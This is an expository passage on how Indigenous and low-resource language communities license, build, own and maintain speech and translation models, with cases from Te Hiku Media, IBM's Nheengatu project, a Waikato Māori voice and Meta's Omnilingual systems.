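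A community without an organisation like Te Hiku would struggle to check applicants and collect payments. The Mozilla Data Collective, a platform that the Mozilla Foundation launched in September 2025 with over 300 datasets, offers to do part of this work. Data owners keep their rights and choose an existing licence or write their own, and the platform checks the identity of those who download. By June 2026, owners could also approve or reject individual requests, but SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the payment system had not yet launched. Under the Mozilla Foundation's announced plan, owners set the price and keep all of it, and the buyer pays the platform another 5%.

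The platform has grown, though reports disagree on how much. Pangeanic, a company that supplies data through it, repeats the Collective's count of more than 190 organisations and 600 datasets, while *Mozilla sets up UK data firm* gives 160 organisations and around 850 datasets. Neither figure shows how many datasets have restrictive terms, since owners can also publish under Creative Commons. The platform hosts the Dholuo dataset under NOODL.

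The provider terms in Mozilla Data Collective's *Terms of Service* (2025) require individual arbitration of disputes and rule out class actions. Several communities with the same complaint against the platform would probably have to pursue it separately.

### Damage containment

Pinhanez and colleagues, a Brazilian team, worked with the Guarani Mbya under rules stricter than any of these licences. The rules, which the team calls "damage containment", prohibited sharing data or models and prohibited testing prototypes without the community's authorisation. They are meant to keep an experiment's results where the researchers can still withdraw them if something goes wrong.

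The translation model that inserted Jesus into a sentence about tapirs shows why this might matter. Such a mistake is a useful finding in a laboratory. But if the team had put the model online, people could have used it to fill websites with biblical Guarani stories, which the next crawler would have collected.

Containment also helps where licences are weak. Licences work only if people obey them, but people can't break the terms of a model they don't have. However, containment depends entirely on the researchers' good faith, and it leaves them in control of a model built from the community's language. It makes most sense as a temporary rule for experiments, because a community that wants to run the model itself will eventually need a copy.

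### Can anyone enforce a restrictive licence?

Suppose a company downloads the ten hours of isiXhosa recordings for "research" and later adds them to the training data of a commercial speech model. People outside the company probably wouldn't notice, because the model wouldn't play the recordings back and a slight improvement in its isiXhosa could have come from other data. If the speakers did find out, they would still have to sue, perhaps in another country and against a much richer opponent.

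The law may not protect them either. Creative Commons explains that its licences don't regulate uses that don't need the owner's permission. Esethu's research licence is a standard Creative Commons one, and NOODL builds on the same system. The licences' restrictions may have no force against training in a country where copyright law lets developers train without permission. A signed contract, like the one for Papa Reo, doesn't depend on copyright, but it generally binds only the person who signed it, so it wouldn't stop a stranger who obtained a leaked copy.

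Te Hiku's approach works best here, mainly because it keeps the recordings on its own systems. The licence sets out the terms for people who request access, but Te Hiku enforces them mostly by keeping the archive locked. Locking the archive can't protect Te Hiku's broadcasts, which anyone can record. Kukutai concludes that, without a Māori data sovereignty law, communities may be the best defence against misuse.

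The other licences still have some use even when enforcement is weak. A clear clause about fees gives a large company's lawyers a reason to ask before a product goes on sale. Someone determined to cheat will also cheat under CC BY, by leaving out the credit, but under Esethu the owner loses the money meant to pay for the next recordings rather than an acknowledgement.

### Reuse and replication

Supporters of open data also complain that these licences restrict material that everybody could share. NOODL and Esethu's research licence, for example, each require adapted versions to keep that licence. A student combining the Dholuo and isiXhosa recordings into one published dataset would have to release it under both, and their terms conflict. With dozens of local licences, somebody building a speech recogniser for many African languages might spend more time on permissions than on the recogniser.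 Marivate, who supports data sovereignty, accepts that this kind of governance takes time and trust and limits how fast projects can grow.

Tarkowski replies that the delay has a purpose: a company that has to write to the people behind a dataset learns that they exist and may work with them. Omino similarly says that the communities she consulted want to share but find that the present form of openness harms them. Tarkowski's argument is fair when the company is large and somebody replies to its letter. It is less convincing when the request comes from a student in Berlin with a deadline, or when a team as small as Te Hiku's has many requests to answer.

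A better reply is that without a restrictive licence, there may be no data to reuse. Rajab and colleagues describe an earlier project that produced more than 5,000 translated sentences in Oshindonga, a dialect of Oshiwambo. The project team never released them because they couldn't find an African-centred licence that would benefit the people who had created the data. A licence like Esethu would have led to more reuse of that dataset.

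Restricting access is harder to defend when it prevents replication. Duncan and colleagues don't give outsiders access to Te Taumata, because they made it for their own language community and want to protect that community's sovereignty. They say that others working on Māori speech recognition do contact them to collaborate and share tools. But an independent researcher can't check the fall from 27% to 10%, look for errors in the test, or find out whether a newer version of Whisper has caught up. Damage containment has the same drawback, since other researchers can't download and test the Brazilian team's earlier Nheengatu translator as they can the one Carraro and colleagues published.

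Keeping Te Taumata secret has one technical advantage, which is that nobody outside Te Hiku can train on it. Developers often train on public tests, sometimes by accident because a crawler picks up the answers, and a model can then score well by remembering them. A high score on Te Taumata from an outside model would therefore mean more than the same score on a public test such as FLEURS.

Te Hiku could also let people check its results without handing over the recordings. It already runs Whisper and Meta's model on Te Taumata, so it could run other people's models on request and publish the scores. An auditor whom the iwi trusted could compare a sample of the recordings with their transcripts on Te Hiku's premises. This would take staff time, and outsiders would still have to rely on the auditor, but they would have more reason to believe the 10% figure than if they had only Te Hiku's word.

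## Taking over the model and keeping it running

Te Hiku can withhold its recordings, or a faulty version of its recogniser, because it keeps both on its own computers. Most community-led projects haven't reached that stage. When Pinhanez and colleagues proposed the community-led cycle in 2024, they wrote that their project would really succeed once communities could develop, use, manage and govern the tools without the researchers. This independence, called model appropriation, requires more than a copy of the model.

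### What a community has to hold

| What the community needs | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| The weights | Whoever has them can switch the tool off or replace it |
| The training data | The community can run the model but can't correct the sentences it learned from, or retrain it without a withdrawn story |
| The training code | Someone has to work out again how to prepare the data and which settings to use |
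| A computer, owned or rented | The weights are a file that nobody can use |
| People who can retrain the model | The tool stays as it was when the developers left |
| Money | The computer and the people go when the grant ends |
| Legal title | A former partner can claim the model or license it to others |

A practical test is whether the community could keep using the tool and produce its next version if the original developers left. Someone who has downloaded Whisper could keep using it but couldn't produce the next version, because OpenAI published the weights but not the training audio. The Icelanders who helped improve GPT-4 could neither keep using it nor produce its next version without OpenAI.

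A community that takes over a model rarely owns it outright, because the base model's licence still applies. *Māori Data Sovereignty in AI Development*, a University of Waikato report on models released up to mid-2024, gives examples. Meta promoted Llama 2 as open source, but its licence didn't meet the usual definition. To download Llama 3.1, the researchers had to send Meta their names, dates of birth, affiliations and job titles and wait for approval. Mistral 7B, from a French company, came with an ordinary open-source licence.

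### Open code, governed data

Pinhanez and colleagues propose a way to divide these things up. In older language software, the code and the knowledge of the language are hard to separate. A programmer who writes a spell checker may put the rules for prefixes and suffixes directly into the program, so publishing the program also publishes part of what speakers taught the programmer.

They suggest putting this knowledge into a single fine-tuned model for each language, which they call an Indigenous Language Model. General-purpose programs would turn dictionary entries and sentences into training exercises. For example, a program could remove a letter from a correct sentence, and the model would learn to restore it. The same model would complete words, correct spelling or translate, depending on its instructions. The programs would be open source, so anyone could help maintain them, while the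 community would control the sentences, the fine-tuned weights and their use.

This would make a takeover easier, because a community of 6,000 wouldn't need its own programmers for most of the code. An improvement made for Nheengatu could also help Guarani Mbya without either community seeing the other's data. But the separation isn't perfect, because some of the programs would need knowledge of the particular language, such as the mistakes its writers usually make. The team wrote that it was an open question how speakers, linguists and outside developers could work on those programs together without weakening the community's control.

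As of 2024, the team hadn't built such a model, and each tool in its prototypes was a separate program. The team had tried its method for training a spell checker only on Portuguese, with about 61% accuracy, and called the whole strategy "still a research question".

Later work hasn't answered this question. The website of Yẽgatu Digital, the team's project in the Amazon, describes tools that are still separate components. The spell checker for Nheengatu (spelled Yẽgatu locally) handles only stress marks. The idea of training a model to produce all the valid forms of a dictionary word is "yet to be verified in practice".

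### Classrooms on the Rio Negro

IBM still runs the models. *Desenvolvimento de aplicativo Android para facilitar a escrita em Nheengatu* (2024) describes an Android app that Machado, Assis and colleagues built as students at Insper, a college in São Paulo. The app sends what a user types to IBM's servers, which translate it, correct it and suggest the next word. IBM also handles logins and data storage. If IBM closed the service, users would have little more than a text box and a row of special letters.

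The Baré communities who use the tools control other parts of the project. According to Yẽgatu Digital, a regional assembly approved the partnership in April 2024 and allowed the researchers onto Indigenous land. The team then visited two villages about five hours by boat from the nearest town. Juruti, with about 20 families, agreed to weekly workshops if the team supplied the equipment. Teachers in Tabocal dos Pereira, with about 100 families, wanted the tools to use the local spelling, which required major changes. In May 2025 the federation of Indigenous organisations in the region, FOIRN, signed a cooperation agreement with the University of São Paulo.

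Two months later the team installed a classroom in each village, with 20 tablets, a satellite connection and a solar panel. An anonymous donor covered the cost, which Yẽgatu Digital puts at about US$8,500 per classroom. A community member trained by the team runs each classroom, with money from the university's AI centre.

*Designing a writing assistant for the Nheengatu Language* (Pinhanez, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports that two local teachers corrected dictionary entries and picked out words unsuitable for school. Students proposed names for the app, and the winner, *Pinimasa Yẽgatu Rupi* ("Writing in Yẽgatu"), got 37 of 96 votes. The paper reports no transfer of weights, data or code. The researchers considered it too early to judge the project fully, but FOIRN was already interested in adding ten more schools.

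Starting with classrooms may be sensible, because a village that has only just got fast internet can do more with tablets and a trained technician than with a file of model weights. But each additional school would also depend on IBM's servers, so the damage would be greater if IBM later withdrew.

### A voice for three tribes

A project at the University of Waikato in New Zealand has come closer to a handover. Te Taka Keegan, a professor there, and his master's student Kingsley Eng built a synthetic voice that reads text aloud in the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect of Māori. IEEE Spectrum's *Māori Text-to-Speech Model Spurns Big Tech's Values* (2026) describes how they built it.

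Ngaringi Katipa, a translator and educator, agreed to be the voice. She first read passages from books, which gave 4.5 hours of speech. She then read sentences and words, including very rare ones, from a list by Keegan's brother Peter, an expert in Māori linguistics. After cleaning, Eng had 7 hours and 45 minutes of recordings, though developers usually recommend hundreds of hours.

Eng got more out of them by giving the model pronunciation rules. A model that receives plain letters has to learn on its own that *wh* usually sounds like *f*, and that vowel length separates *keke* (cake) from *kēkē* (armpit) and *kekē* (to creak). Eng first converted the text into phonemes, symbols that stand for sounds, using the open-source program eSpeak NG. The program had a trial set of Māori rules, which the researchers adapted further. He then compared three open-source speech generators, Matcha-TTS,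 Tacotron2 and Piper. Piper gave the best results and can run on a local computer without an internet connection.

The finished voice had a word error rate of 6.78%. Researchers usually measure this rate by having a person or a speech recogniser transcribe the synthetic speech, so it shows how intelligible the voice is but is weak evidence about its dialect. A professional Māori evaluator separately rated the voice's pronunciation, naturalness and expressiveness during development.

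The researchers also played human and synthetic recordings to 68 fluent speakers, who told them apart 65% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. If listeners truly recognised a proportion *r* of the recordings and guessed the rest, then

*r* + (1 − *r*) ÷ 2 = 0.65, so *r* = 0.30.

On that assumption, the listeners could hear the difference in only about three recordings out of ten. Some listeners were Katipa's relatives, so strangers might have done worse.

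Google helped pay for this with an unsolicited gift. University of Waikato's *A voice for the future* (2025) reports that Keegan first wondered whether the email was a hoax. The amount is confidential but substantial, and it let him employ Eng and several language experts and pay Katipa fairly. Google set no conditions and claimed no share of the result. The project shows that a small team can build a good voice from open-source parts, but it doesn't show that an iwi could easily find the money to do the same.

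Keegan says the voice belongs to Katipa under ordinary intellectual property law. In Māori terms, he regards it as a treasure from her ancestors that belongs to the collective and that she protects for her grandchildren. He has therefore not released the model publicly. In May 2026 he was still discussing guardianship with Katipa's three iwi, Waikato, Maniapoto and Raukawa. He wants them to hold it instead of the university. Catalyst IT, a Wellington company, donated web hosting and the computing power to run the voice for one year.

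An agreement among three guardians will have to cover disagreements, such as whether a bank can use the voice for its telephone line if two iwi agree but the third refuses. Katipa or her family may also want a way to withdraw the voice. The end of the free hosting is less serious, because the iwi could run Piper on their own computer, though any website that used the donated server would have to move. Finding someone to retrain the voice may be harder. Eng has since taken a job at a toolmaking company, which leaves Keegan, who has also offered to help other iwi build voices in their own dialects.

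### Language models on gaming hardware

Keegan wants each people to eventually have its own large language model, such as one for Maniapoto and another for Tūhoe, trained on its own speech. In *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Māori-led sovereign AI* (Te Ao Māori News, 2026), he said that dialects hold a richness that general Māori often lacks. The earlier Waikato report shows how much harder this would be than building a voice.

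A community could not train such a model from scratch. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1 on 16,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, which cost US$25,000 to US$30,000 each, or US$400 million to US$480 million for the chips alone. Even a community with that much money couldn't find enough text, since Meta used more than 15 trillion tokens.

The Waikato researchers instead worked mostly with graphics cards made for gaming computers, which had 11 or 24 gigabytes of memory. They kept the cards and the data on the university's Hamilton campus so that no data had to go overseas. A model with 7 billion weights needs 28 gigabytes if each weight is stored in 32 bits, which is too much for either card. Storing the weights in 4 bits makes them less precise but reduces this to 3.5 gigabytes. In practice, the compressed Llama 2 needed 5 to 6 gigabytes to answer questions and 13 to 14 for fine-tuning, which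 also has to store intermediate results.

They saved more memory with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. For example, a block of weights with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA might add the product of two thin blocks, one with 8 columns and the other with 8 rows, which together have only 65,536 numbers to train, or 0.4% as many.

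Data was a bigger problem. The team had theses, old newspapers, parliamentary debates, a Bible, Wikipedia articles and government documents from a web crawl, but no good collection of questions and answers in Māori for teaching a chatbot to respond. It translated about 30% of an English collection with Google Translate, although a native speaker found that such translations tended to be poor.

| Model | What the researchers did | Result |
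|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Fine-tuned it on Māori sentences | Repetitive strings of words |
| mT5 | Fine-tuned it to replace doubled vowels with macrons | Almost perfect on a small dataset |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | Fine-tuned it on translated questions, theses and other text | A mixture of English and Māori, with repetition and invented facts |
| InternLM2, 7 billion | Trained it further on theses, then fine-tuned it | Translated the questions instead of answering them |
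| Llama 3 and Phi-3, several sizes | Gave them passages from a Māori document with each question | Mostly poor answers, or "I don't know" |
| Mistral NeMo, 12 billion | Did the same | Reasonable answers |
| Whisper large-v3 | Tested it unchanged | Very good transcripts |

The fine-tuned Llama 2 produced one answer in which the governments of India and Asia had made the Treaty of Waitangi. The researchers blamed poor or limited training data for most of the bad results and stopped fine-tuning chatbots. They preferred to give an unmodified model relevant passages along with the question, which is less likely to harm its existing ability in Māori. But the software that chose the passages didn't seem to have been built for Māori, so the models may have received the wrong ones.

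This was an exploration, with a few questions per model and no systematic scores. The models are also old now, and newer ones that a community can download would probably do much better. IEEE Spectrum reports that ChatGPT and Claude write fluent standard Māori, but better models don't supply the missing Maniapoto text. The success with macrons suggests that small, well-defined tools are a more realistic goal for a local team, because the team could generate the training examples automatically from correct Māori text.

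### Te Hiku's computers and Papa Reo's grant

Te Hiku has nearly everything a community needs to hold a model. It trains its recogniser on a cluster of graphics processors in Kaitāia, a town in the far north. The Institute of Directors' *Future-proofing te reo with data science* reports that Te Hiku got the processors at half price through an NVIDIA programme. Karen Hao, who visited for the Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People*, saw the machine on a rack in the back room of an old building. Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, sees a choice between paying somebody else for services and creating jobs in the community.

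Public money made much of this possible. An earlier state fund helped place Keoni Mahelona, an engineer and physicist, at Te Hiku to build its technical skills, according to Waatea News' *Papa Reo digital vision wins science fund backing* (2019). RNZ's *Digital platform to ease access of te reo Māori for 21st century* (2019) reported that in October 2019 the government awarded Te Hiku and its technical partner, Dragonfly Data Science, NZ$13 million over seven years for the Papa Reo language platform, an average of almost NZ$1.9 million a year. By 2022 Mahelona put the funding for Te Hiku's language technology at $15 million.

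Papa Reo was one of four projects to share NZ$49 million between 2020 and 2027, according to *Data Science platform*, a page from New Zealand's business and innovation ministry (MBIE). It is unclear what will replace that money. The ministry gave Te Hiku a separate grant in 2023 to explore language tools for climate change research. MBIE's *He tipu ka hua investment programme* offers up to NZ$31 million over five years for Māori-led research of all kinds.

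Neither can replace Papa Reo's grant. Research funds usually pay for something new, but a working speech recogniser needs somebody to replace a failed disk or update the software. Te Hiku could perhaps cover some of this cost by charging outside users of its speech tools. A community without Te Hiku's radio station, archive and decade of technical experience would find that much harder.

### Why upkeep is the weak point

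A tool can stop working even if nobody changes its code. The Waikato researchers found that code could fail after only a few months because a software library it depended on had changed. They began using a system called Docker to package each program with the exact versions of everything it needed. This lets another person run the same program on another machine, but it also preserves any security flaws in the old software. Somebody therefore still has to update a tool that is connected to the internet.

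Adapting tools for phones causes similar trouble. IBM's team first built its Nheengatu tools for the web and then needed an Android version. The team's leader, Claudio Pinhanez, recalled in an account by Insper that nobody on his team could make one at the time. Four students built it as their final project. They had no direct contact with Indigenous users, so they tested the app with volunteers from their college.

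A later expert inspection found 20 usability problems, four of them serious. For example, choosing a larger text size broke the layout of the top menu. Such problems are normal for a student prototype, and a developer could fix them. But new phones and new versions of Android will cause more of them after the students have graduated. A village school may then have no Android developer to fix them, since even a research laboratory at IBM can lack one.

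Base models also go out of date. The Nheengatu translator began as WMT19, a Facebook model, according to IBM Research's *Can AI help to promote endangered Indigenous languages?*, and the Yẽgatu Digital website still described it as the base in 2025. A community can't simply move its fine-tuning to a newer model, because fine-tuning adjusts the old model's weights. It has to fine-tune the new model on the original sentences.

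The cleaned sentences are therefore worth more in the long run than any model trained on them. If the developers can hand over only part of a project at first, they should hand over the data, with clear instructions for using it, before the weights. A community with only the weights has a translator that works today but can't improve, whereas the data would let it hire someone in five years to build a better one.

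AI coding assistants may reduce the need for specialists. In Papua New Guinea, the Hula community runs its own platform for documenting its language. *Vavanagi* (2026) describes how a community member with technical skills, but no background in web development, used these assistants to adapt the platform to local needs. The assistants can also help with routine repairs, such as finding out why an update broke a program. Somebody still has to notice the fault and check the repair, and if only one person does this, the community will have trouble when that person leaves. Many coding assistants are commercial services, so the community would still rely on an outside company, though one that is easier to replace.

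Communities can also choose tools that need less maintenance. A synthetic voice that runs offline on a spare computer may keep working for years, and a searchable dictionary needs very little computing power. A chatbot looks more impressive in a grant application, but these tools are more likely to still work after the grant ends.

### Renting instead

A community can avoid most of this work by using a commercial service, because the company repairs the app, replaces old models and pays the engineers. The service may also be better than anything the community could build, as Whisper's transcripts at Waikato suggest. Jones, however, said in Scoop (2024) that the "bad pronunciation" of Google's and OpenAI's tools showed that no proficient Māori speakers had helped to make them. His criticism doesn't necessarily conflict with the Waikato result, because it concerned how the tools pronounce Māori,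 while Whisper turns speech into text.

A school that rents a model has little say when something goes wrong. Like the Icelandic volunteers, it can't go back to an older version if a new one is worse. The company can also raise the price or withdraw the service, and it has little commercial reason not to when a language has few speakers.

A community could instead rent only the computer and run its own model on it. Suppose a suitable machine costs US$10,000 to buy or US$1 an hour to rent. If the community runs a service day and night, renting costs more than buying after about 14 months. If it needs the machine only to retrain a model for ten hours a week, renting is clearly cheaper, because it could rent for 19 years before spending US$10,000. These prices are invented and leave out electricity and repairs, which would make buying more expensive.

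Renting computing power means putting the data on another company's machines. The NZ Herald reported that Te Tumu Paeroa, which administers Māori land trusts, made an agreement with Microsoft for a cloud service that keeps its data in New Zealand. This addresses the worry about data going overseas, but Microsoft still runs the computers, and a foreign company may have to obey its home country's courts. A community with especially sensitive recordings might train on its own slower machine and use rented machines only for material it would be willing to broadcast.

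Whether it rents a computer or a finished service, the community should keep its own copy of the data, the code and any weights it is entitled to. If the provider changes its terms, a community running its own model can move it to another computer. A community that used a finished service can't take the company's model, but it will still have its own sentences and recordings to start again with.

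## What each route gains and what it costs

Two teams have built machine translators for Nheengatu. The IBM and University of São Paulo team, whose tools run in two village classrooms on the Rio Negro, keeps its sentences and models private, while Carraro and colleagues published four models in October 2026 for anyone to download. Both teams drew on some of the same dictionaries and textbooks, so comparing them gives a fair idea of what a project gains and loses by being open.

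### An open translator for Nheengatu

Of the open team's 14,500 sentence pairs, 13,025 went into training and the rest into checking and testing. Dictionary examples are the largest group (4,615), followed by sentences that linguists had annotated for grammar (2,484) and the translated constitution (2,031). Another 1,156 come from transcribed conversation. The team fine-tuned two sizes of NLLB-200, Meta's 200-language translator. It measured the results with chrF++, which counts matching words as well as matching letters. One of its two final versions scored as follows:

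| Test | Into Nheengatu | Into Portuguese | Leaving the Portuguese untranslated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles of the constitution | 32.8 | 38.1 | 13.8 |
| Dictionary-style sentences | 64.5 | 58.8 | 12.2 |
| Conversation | 47.5 | 49.4 | 9.3 |

Legal text was the hardest to translate, and neither longer training nor a larger model helped translate it into Nheengatu, partly because many legal terms have no settled equivalent in the language. The team was still missing 54 terms, and the largest modern dictionary had a usable match for only one of them.

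An earlier version of the model, trained only on written text, scored 23 both into Nheengatu and into Portuguese on a set of conversations that the team used to check its progress. The team then added 3,408 pairs, including all the transcribed speech, and the scores rose to 47 into Nheengatu and 50 into Portuguese. Scores on written text changed by less than a point. None of the people in the conversation tests appear in the training data, so the model hadn't simply learned their habits. The other 2,252 new pairs, from dictionaries and schoolbooks, may have helped too, since the team didn't train a version with the speech alone.

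Computing cost very little. One training run of the smaller model took about 1.3 hours on a single high-end graphics processor, which would cost US$6.50 at a rental price of US$5 an hour. The expensive work came earlier, in translating the constitution and writing a doctoral thesis that supplied more than half the dictionary examples.

Carraro and colleagues have designed a 75-item questionnaire in which speakers are paid to judge machine translations mixed with human ones, but they have not yet reported any results. This is a serious gap, because automatic scores can miss obvious faults. When the team forced the machine translator to use terms from a glossary, the share of terms it got right rose from 63% to 83%, but the share of outputs stuck in a repeating loop rose from under 2% to 8%. Even so, the automatic chrF++ score fell by less than a point. A translation that repeats the correct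 sentence three times in a row still scores 71 on this measure.

### Why the two teams' scores can't be ranked

The closed team's scores are higher, but they don't show that its translator is better. *Exploring Performance Variations in Finetuned Translators of Ultra-Low Resource Languages* reports 69.1 into Nheengatu and 66.9 into Portuguese, compared with 64.5 and 58.8 for the open translator on its most similar test.

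The teams calculated their scores differently. The closed team used plain chrF, scored each sentence separately and took the average, so a three-word sentence counted as much as a 20-word one. The open team pooled all its sentences. Suppose a translator scores 100 on a sentence of three words and 30 on a sentence of 20. The average is 65, but weighting by length, which is roughly what pooling does, gives

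(3 × 100 + 20 × 30) ÷ 23 ≈ 39.

Carraro and colleagues rescored their own translations using the closed team's method and got 64.5 and 60.2, so the difference in scoring method explains little of the gap in this case.

The choice of test sentences matters more. The open translator's scores for translating into Nheengatu vary by 32 points depending on the test, while the gap between the teams is less than five points. The closed team tested on 233 short sentences drawn at random from the same collection as its training data, and it hasn't published them.

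IBM could resolve some of this by running its model on the open team's constitutional articles, which anyone may reuse. A better test would have Nheengatu speakers rate both translators on the same new sentences without knowing which system produced each translation. One advantage of the closed team is that it can hear about faults no score would reveal, because it has had people rate an earlier version and has introduced its tools to students and teachers.

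### Publishing without an answer

Carraro and colleagues contacted the Nheengatu Language Academy and released the models despite getting no answer. They write that silence "is not treated as consent" and claim no endorsement.

There is a reasonable case for doing so. The constitution is a public document that its translators meant people to read, and Brazilian copyright law allows anyone to reuse official texts. The academy also isn't the only authority on the language, which has at least four spelling traditions. If the academy's silence could block a project, that one body could deny a translator to every speaker who wanted one. Publishing the models also lets speakers run and change a translator without depending on IBM. The team presents it as an aid to reading and writing, never as a source of official translations, and calls its glossary provisional.

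But if silence isn't consent, the team released the models without consent, and asking the academy didn't change what the team did. The ethics statement doesn't mention approaching FOIRN, the regional federation of Indigenous organisations. The training data also includes conversations and traditional stories, which raise more questions about permission than a constitution does.

The speech and the annotated sentences carry Creative Commons licences that forbid commercial use. The thesis author gave written permission for his dictionary examples. Where permission was still pending, the team published only the software that extracts the text from the original documents.

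Holding text back from the published dataset protects it less than it seems to, because the team had already trained on it. The held-back text supplied about 35% of the training pairs (4,609 of 13,025), if it includes every source that the team doesn't describe as cleared. An author who now refuses permission can keep the text out of the dataset but can't remove its influence from models that people have downloaded. The licences for three of the four models forbid commercial use. The licence for the fourth, built on the Chinese model Qwen, allows it, even though the team trained that model on the same speech data, which is restricted to non-commercial use.

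The team had good reasons to build the translator, but weaker ones to publish the weights when it did. It was already preparing to ask speakers for their opinion, and waiting for their answers while writing to FOIRN would have delayed the release by perhaps a few months. By publishing first, the team made the decision permanent before it had any speaker's judgement of the translations.

The IBM team avoids that risk by keeping its model closed, but IBM still runs the translator on its own servers, so the community isn't in charge of it.

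### Meta's recordings in 1,600 languages

Both Nheengatu projects serve a single language, while Meta has tried to cover more than 1,600 at once, first for speech and then for translation. *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of speech recognisers for these languages, including over 500 that no recogniser had covered before. Anyone can download the models.

The models learned the general patterns of speech from 4.3 million hours of recordings without transcripts, taken from public collections and a large internal one. They learned to transcribe from recordings with matching text, which came from public datasets, companies that license speech, and an internal collection of "publicly available" recordings. "Publicly available" may well mean copied from the web. As with Whisper, outsiders can't check whose voices are in the internal collections.

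Meta also commissioned 3,350 hours of new speech in 348 languages, aiming for ten native speakers per language and an hour from each. Local organisations recruited and paid the speakers, sometimes in hard-to-reach places. The speakers chose from over 1,500 prompts, such as whether it is better to have a few close friends or many acquaintances. They could go off topic, and one person asked to imagine life as a bird ended up describing how the local birds nest.

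Keren and colleagues give a total of 120,710 hours for the whole transcribed collection, but its parts add up to about 178,000. On either figure, the commissioned recordings make up less than 3% of the hours, but adding them, along with some recordings that Meta had funded through Mozilla, greatly reduced errors. The team trained one model with both sets of recordings and another with neither, then tested the two models on similar speech. In languages that were new to the collection, the character error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra characters, was 47% without the recordings and 23% with them. In 13 languages already in the collection, it fell from 39% to 12%.

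This resembles what happened with Nheengatu conversation. Developers can find scripture, dictionaries and laws without contacting speakers, but recordings of people chatting about birds usually have to come from the speakers. Developers therefore most need speakers' cooperation for the data that most improves a tool for everyday speech.

Hiring local speakers didn't eliminate language labelling errors either. For 206 languages, Meta asked speakers recruited by a second supplier to check a few of the first supplier's files. They found material with the wrong language code in 20 of those languages.

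### How the translation data differs

Meta followed with a translation system, *Omnilingual MT*, in March 2026. It relies much more on text written for other purposes. Its developers took about 25 million sentences in more than 2,000 languages from Common Crawl's web pages and PDFs, and sorted them with GlotLID, the language identifier used for FineWeb2. For most small languages, the Bible was the only sizeable source of translated text.

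To make more training pairs, they had existing models translate crawled sentences, a method called back-translation. For example, a model translates a Wolof sentence from the web into English, and the two sentences become a training pair. The method works best when the crawled text is good, because the new model then learns to write real Wolof even if the English is clumsy. If the web page was itself a bad machine translation, the new model learns from that bad Wolof.

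Meta also commissioned some translations. Linguists wrote 605 short paragraphs, about 2,200 sentences, to cover a wide range of grammar and everyday situations. Professional translators then translated them into 109 languages that have little data. In a test on five African languages, fine-tuning a general language model on these sentences raised its average chrF++ score from 14 to 23 for translation into English and from 8 to 22 for translation out of English. A model already built for translation gained four points into English but lost one out of English.

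The developers also learned that suppliers who worked only from English delivered worse translations and charged more. Many older speakers of small languages know Spanish, French, Swahili or Indonesian better than English, so the team offered those as source languages. An organisation that works with the speakers would probably have known this from the start.

### Where quality falls

Meta's largest speech model does well on languages with at least ten hours of transcribed recordings. Its character error rate was below 10% for about 95% of those languages, but for only 36% of the 546 languages with less than ten hours.

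The average character error rate was 3.1% for languages with more than 50 hours and 18% for those with fewer than ten. If errors were randomly distributed, a five-letter word would be transcribed correctly 85% of the time for the first group (0.969^5) and 37% of the time for the second (0.82^5). Real errors cluster, so more words would be correct than this suggests. But many of the test recordings are clean readings of religious texts by a few speakers, and ordinary conversation is harder to transcribe.

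Translation quality falls even further. The scores here are for Meta's largest translation model, on a test that covers eight kinds of text in 275 languages. The last column shows how many languages at each level are in a separate, much broader test made from the Bible:

| Translated pairs available for training | chrF++, into English | chrF++, out of English | Languages in the Bible test |
|---|---|---|---|
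| Over 50 million | 65.1 | 60.7 | 25 |
| 1 million to 50 million | 53.5 | 45.8 | 71 |
| 40,000 to 1 million | 38.7 | 30.8 | 172 |
| 1,000 to 40,000 | 27.6 | 18.8 | 1,289 |
| Under 1,000 | 21.6 | 12.6 | 4 |

More than 80% of the languages in the Bible test have between 1,000 and 40,000 pairs. Scores in different languages aren't strictly comparable, but untranslated Portuguese sentences scored between 9 and 14 in the Nheengatu tests, so translations that score 12.6 are probably close to useless.

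The developers estimate that translation into English is "passable" for 440 of 1,560 languages, meaning that most translations convey the core of a sentence. About 130 are good. This is progress over the earlier NLLB-200, which was passable for 221 languages. However, the estimate is based on automatic scores on the Gospel of John. Many models have probably seen that text in training, and about 30% of its verses closely resemble verses elsewhere in the Bible. Fewer languages would probably be passable on a text such as a letter from a clinic.

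When translating from English, Meta's system produces something better than noise in about 1,200 languages. *Omnilingual MT* acknowledges that no automatic score can show whether those sentences are grammatical or natural. People rated translations in 57 language pairs, giving Meta's system an average of 3.4 out of 5 and the best competing system 2.7. Both systems mostly got the lowest possible score for translations from Spanish into Tzotzil, a Mayan language of Mexico.

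### The case for scale

Most languages will never have a team like Te Hiku's or IBM's. If there were 50 such teams, each able to serve one new language every three years, they would need 240 years to reach the roughly 4,000 Indigenous languages. Over half of those languages may be gone by the end of this century. The number of teams and their pace are invented, but the conclusion would hold unless there were many times more teams.

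Keren and colleagues argue that choosing not to build speech recognition for small languages "is itself a decision". Without this technology, recorded stories and speeches remain hard to search, and speakers lack the dictation, subtitles and voice controls that English speakers have. They also warn that young people may switch to a language with better tools. They don't measure this, and the language a teenager's friends speak probably matters more to her than speech recognition, but a language that phones don't support is still at a disadvantage.

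Open release makes the argument stronger, because a community can improve a mediocre model for its own language. One version of Meta's recogniser can transcribe a language it wasn't trained on if the user supplies a few transcribed recordings. On 32 such languages, its character error rate was 14% with ten examples, compared with 26% for the best model without examples. With German left out of training, a model without examples wrote "vas komt als nekstes" for "was kommt als nächstes" ("what comes next"), while the model with examples made far fewer spelling mistakes.

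Anyone with ten transcribed recordings can add a language. This lets communities add their languages on their own initiative, as Keren and colleagues present it, but it also lets people add a language when the community would have refused them.

### The case for community control

A community that can refuse a project has reason to trust one it accepts. Te Hiku's campaign collected more than 300 hours of Māori speech in ten days, while Meta's paid recordings average under ten hours per language. Contributors had known Te Hiku for decades, so a newcomer couldn't expect the same response. Still, the comparison suggests that community control can make collection fast once people trust the collector.

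Community control also makes a tool more likely to suit its users. Te Hiku's specialists held back a speech recogniser because it made mistakes with their elders' pronunciation, which a developer tracking average performance across 1,600 languages would have no reason to notice.

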